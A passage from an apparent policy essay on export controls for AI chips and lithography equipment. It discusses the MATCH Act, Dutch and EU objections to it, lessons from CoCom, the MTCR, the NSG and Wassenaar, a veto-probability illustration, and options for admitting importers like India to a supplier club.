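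The Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to equipment from the listed countries and to the servicing of that equipment in the factories concerned. For exports to those factories, the controls would cover foreign-made goods with any amount of controlled American content. The department could postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days. It could lift the controls for an ally that aligned its own controls with America's, but would have to restore them if that ally later weakened its rules.

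The deadline has changed as the bill has moved through Congress. The original version gave allies 150 days, named five Chinese companies and banned sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House committee extended the deadline to 240 days. Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that by late November the deadline was again 150 days and Congress was negotiating to attach the bill to its annual defence act.

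Supporters have some evidence that voluntary coordination is too slow. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed on lithography controls in 2023, but the Dutch did not extend theirs to some older machines until September 2024. Just Security describes Chinese companies rushing to buy those machines in the meantime. A fixed deadline would shorten such delays, although Chinese buyers would know how long they had to stockpile.

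The bill would hit the Netherlands, home of ASML, hardest. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and that the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it if it passed. His immediate aim was to get it removed from the defence act, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)).

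The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026). By 5 December he had announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

ASML could also face conflicting laws. In April China gave itself the power to forbid companies operating there from complying with foreign rules that it thinks reach improperly into other countries. Just Security argues that allies could avoid the conflict by adopting the controls themselves, which it describes as an assertion of sovereignty. This would simplify ASML's legal position, but a government exercises little sovereignty when it passes a law to meet another country's deadline under threat of losing control over its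 own exports.

The Dutch case should discourage importers who expect their assets to give them a say. The Netherlands has far more leverage than India, because chipmakers cannot replace ASML's most advanced machines. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the country joined Pax Silica in June. Five months later, its ministers were lobbying against a bill that would override their decisions. They may still succeed, but they have to petition another country's legislature as outsiders.

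Members of a supplier club can also be under pressure to comply. CoCom was voluntary, but from 1951 the United States threatened, under the Battle Act, to end aid to any country that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. Even so, companies in member states sometimes broke the rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery.

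Allies' laws are probably no longer the main obstacle. Wolf and Weinstein wrote in 2022 that most allies lacked the authority to aim controls at particular countries. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that allies can generally introduce some controls on advanced chips and equipment beyond the clubs' lists, and that their capacity to enforce and willingness to act also matter. The MATCH Act could force a reluctant government to adopt a rule, but would have more trouble making its officials look hard for violations.

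### How the risk of a veto grows

A new club would have to decide how to admit later members. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real club. Suppose that a club admits members by consensus, and that each of its n members has the same chance p of blocking a particular candidate, independently of the others. One member lets the bid through with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the bid fails is therefore:

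1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a 2% chance for each member. The last column shows what would happen if the club needed two objections to reject a candidate.

| Members | Bid fails if one member can block | Bid fails only if two or more object |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 14.8% |
| 48 | 62.1% | 24.9% |

The MTCR had 34 members when India applied, and the NSG had 48. Even if each government is 98% likely to agree, a candidate for a club the size of the NSG is more likely to fail than succeed. For a candidate to have the same chance as in the five-member club, each of the 48 members could have only about a 0.2% chance of blocking it.

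Governments do not decide independently. In 2008, none of the last objectors to India's waiver wanted to be the only one opposing it, and in 2016 other doubters could rely on China to block the bid. If the 34 members always voted in five blocs, each with a 2% chance of blocking, the failure rate would be 9.6%, down from 49.7% when members vote independently. If one member is certain to object, as China was in 2016, the bid fails however small the club is.

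The formula fits unrelated quarrels best, such as Italy's dispute with India over the two marines. Each extra member brings its own neighbours, trade disputes and court cases, any of which could give it a reason to ask for more time. These quarrels can also end, so a bid that fails one year may succeed the next, as India's did at the MTCR.

### Four ways to include an importer

| Design | Access to chips | Voice | Veto risk |
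|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent status with licence benefits | Easier licensing, which the supplier can withdraw | None | None |
| A seat without a vote | No automatic change | Can attend, comment and share information | None |
| Full membership by consensus | No right to buy, if the club copies the MTCR | A vote on the control list | High, both at entry and afterwards |
| Membership by published criteria with a no-block pledge | The same, unless the founders promise more | A vote on the control list | Lower at entry, unchanged afterwards |

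Adherent status would be the easiest to introduce. An importer would adopt the suppliers' rules on re-exports and data centres, and each supplier would ease its licensing in return. The United States did something similar for India in 2011 and has done so since 2024 for countries that match its controls on certain technologies.

But a supplier can withdraw the benefit as easily as it granted it. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* notes that partners have little confidence that the United States will remain committed, and argues that Washington should make commitments of its own instead of relying on "one-way supplication". Under a chip agreement, suppliers could promise a year's notice before withdrawing a benefit, except in an emergency. That would help a company planning a data centre more than a general statement about trusted partners.

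An importing state with a seat but no vote could give suppliers information they lack about buyers. An Indian licensing official, for example, could warn members about buyers that India had noticed first. The official could also learn that Japan had refused a buyer who was now approaching a dealer in Chennai. Members would have to trust the importer with confidential information, but they could start with a few cases and share more if nothing leaked.

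A right to be consulted would let an importing state argue its case before a rule was final, but not block the rule. India had such a right under the 2008 waiver, and the NSG still tightened its enrichment rules. The right would be more useful if suppliers had to give written reasons for rejecting a proposal, because the importer could then show whether they had considered its arguments.

India obtained full membership in three clubs that decide by consensus. In a chip club, this design would give India the most say, but it would also let any single member keep India out or, once India had joined, let India block the addition of a new chip to the control list. Chip technology changes quickly, so a veto over the list would do more harm than in a club that controls nerve-agent chemicals. Founders with Wassenaar in mind would have good reason to avoid this design.

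Published criteria would make entry more predictable. The club could require, for example, a re-export law in force for two years, regular figures on refused licences, and checks on large cloud customers. Members would promise not to block a candidate that met the criteria. That promise would go further than the one in the 2016 Grossi draft, which would have bound only the new entrant.

If deciding whether a candidate met the criteria also required consensus, a hostile member could still block admission by disputing the evidence. A two-thirds vote or an independent panel would avoid this, but founders would have to accept it before they knew who might apply. Founders might also write the criteria to suit particular friends. The pledge would cover only admission, so the new member could still veto changes to the list unless the club decided those by a majority too.

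For most importers, adherent status combined with a non-voting seat looks most realistic. Suppliers could offer it without risking deadlock like Wassenaar's, and they would see how an importer behaved before deciding whether to give it a vote. India might dislike the lesser status after being a full member elsewhere. According to the Atlantic Council, India, Singapore and the UAE all objected to their second-tier place in the AI Diffusion Rule, partly because of what it implied about their standing.

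### Whether graduation would help importers as a group

The best argument for graduation is that chip suppliers cannot control chips on their own after selling them. They need help from customs officers, company registries and data-centre inspectors in the buying countries, who are more likely to act if their own government helped to write the rules. India's record gives this some support, since it rewrote its national control list before joining Wassenaar and still updates it every year, although Wassenaar cannot punish members that do not. An importer with no prospect of a say in the rules has less reason to build a control system, and more reason to welcome Chinese suppliers.

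Sceptics can answer that India updated its list and still let sensitive electronics go to Russia. They can also point to Singapore, which offered to help with checks soon after the United States restricted it, without being promised membership. Pressure seems to have worked faster on Singapore than admission did on India.

But Singapore is a small trading state whose economy depends on its reputation with foreign companies. India refused to sign the NPT through decades of sanctions, and it might respond to threats over chips with the same stubbornness. The Russian trade is a better argument for putting the most important commitments in writing before admission than for excluding India. Suppliers that want India to stop AI servers from reaching Russia would need to make that an explicit condition of admission, because none of the three clubs it joined did so.

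The first argument against graduation is that suppliers would choose importers with busy ports, large markets or a great deal of capital. Those countries would gain better access and a reason to defend the rules, while the others would lose their most powerful allies. India had long attacked the clubs as unfair to developing countries, but it asked the NSG to judge its application on its own. If a chip club admitted India and the UAE, its members could claim that it represented importers, even though Kenya and Bangladesh would be no better off.

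Even the favoured importers might gain less than they expected. Pax Silica members can get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but the Atlantic Council finds that foreign companies appear ineligible to join the groups that sell these products under the American export programme. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official quoted in the Fudan analysis, thought the withdrawn chip rule could help prevent diversion but worried that Washington meant to use it as leverage over allies. Importers who join on such terms may get better treatment as customers but have little influence over the rules.

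A state that criticized a supplier club can remain a critic after joining. Brazil kept arguing for access to technology even while it chaired the MTCR. One or two importing states inside a chip club could do the same, and without them no member would have much reason to argue for access. But Brazil had no mandate from other developing countries, and nothing obliges a new member to speak for states still outside the club.

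Published criteria would help a little by showing uninvited countries what they had to do to join. Many would still find the requirements too expensive. A government whose universities want a few hundred processors should not have to build a licensing service and a corps of data-centre inspectors to get them. It needs a reliable supply more than a vote in the club, and suppliers could meet that need by permanently exempting small orders. The Diffusion Rule and the withdrawn draft both treated small orders more leniently, but that leniency disappeared with them.
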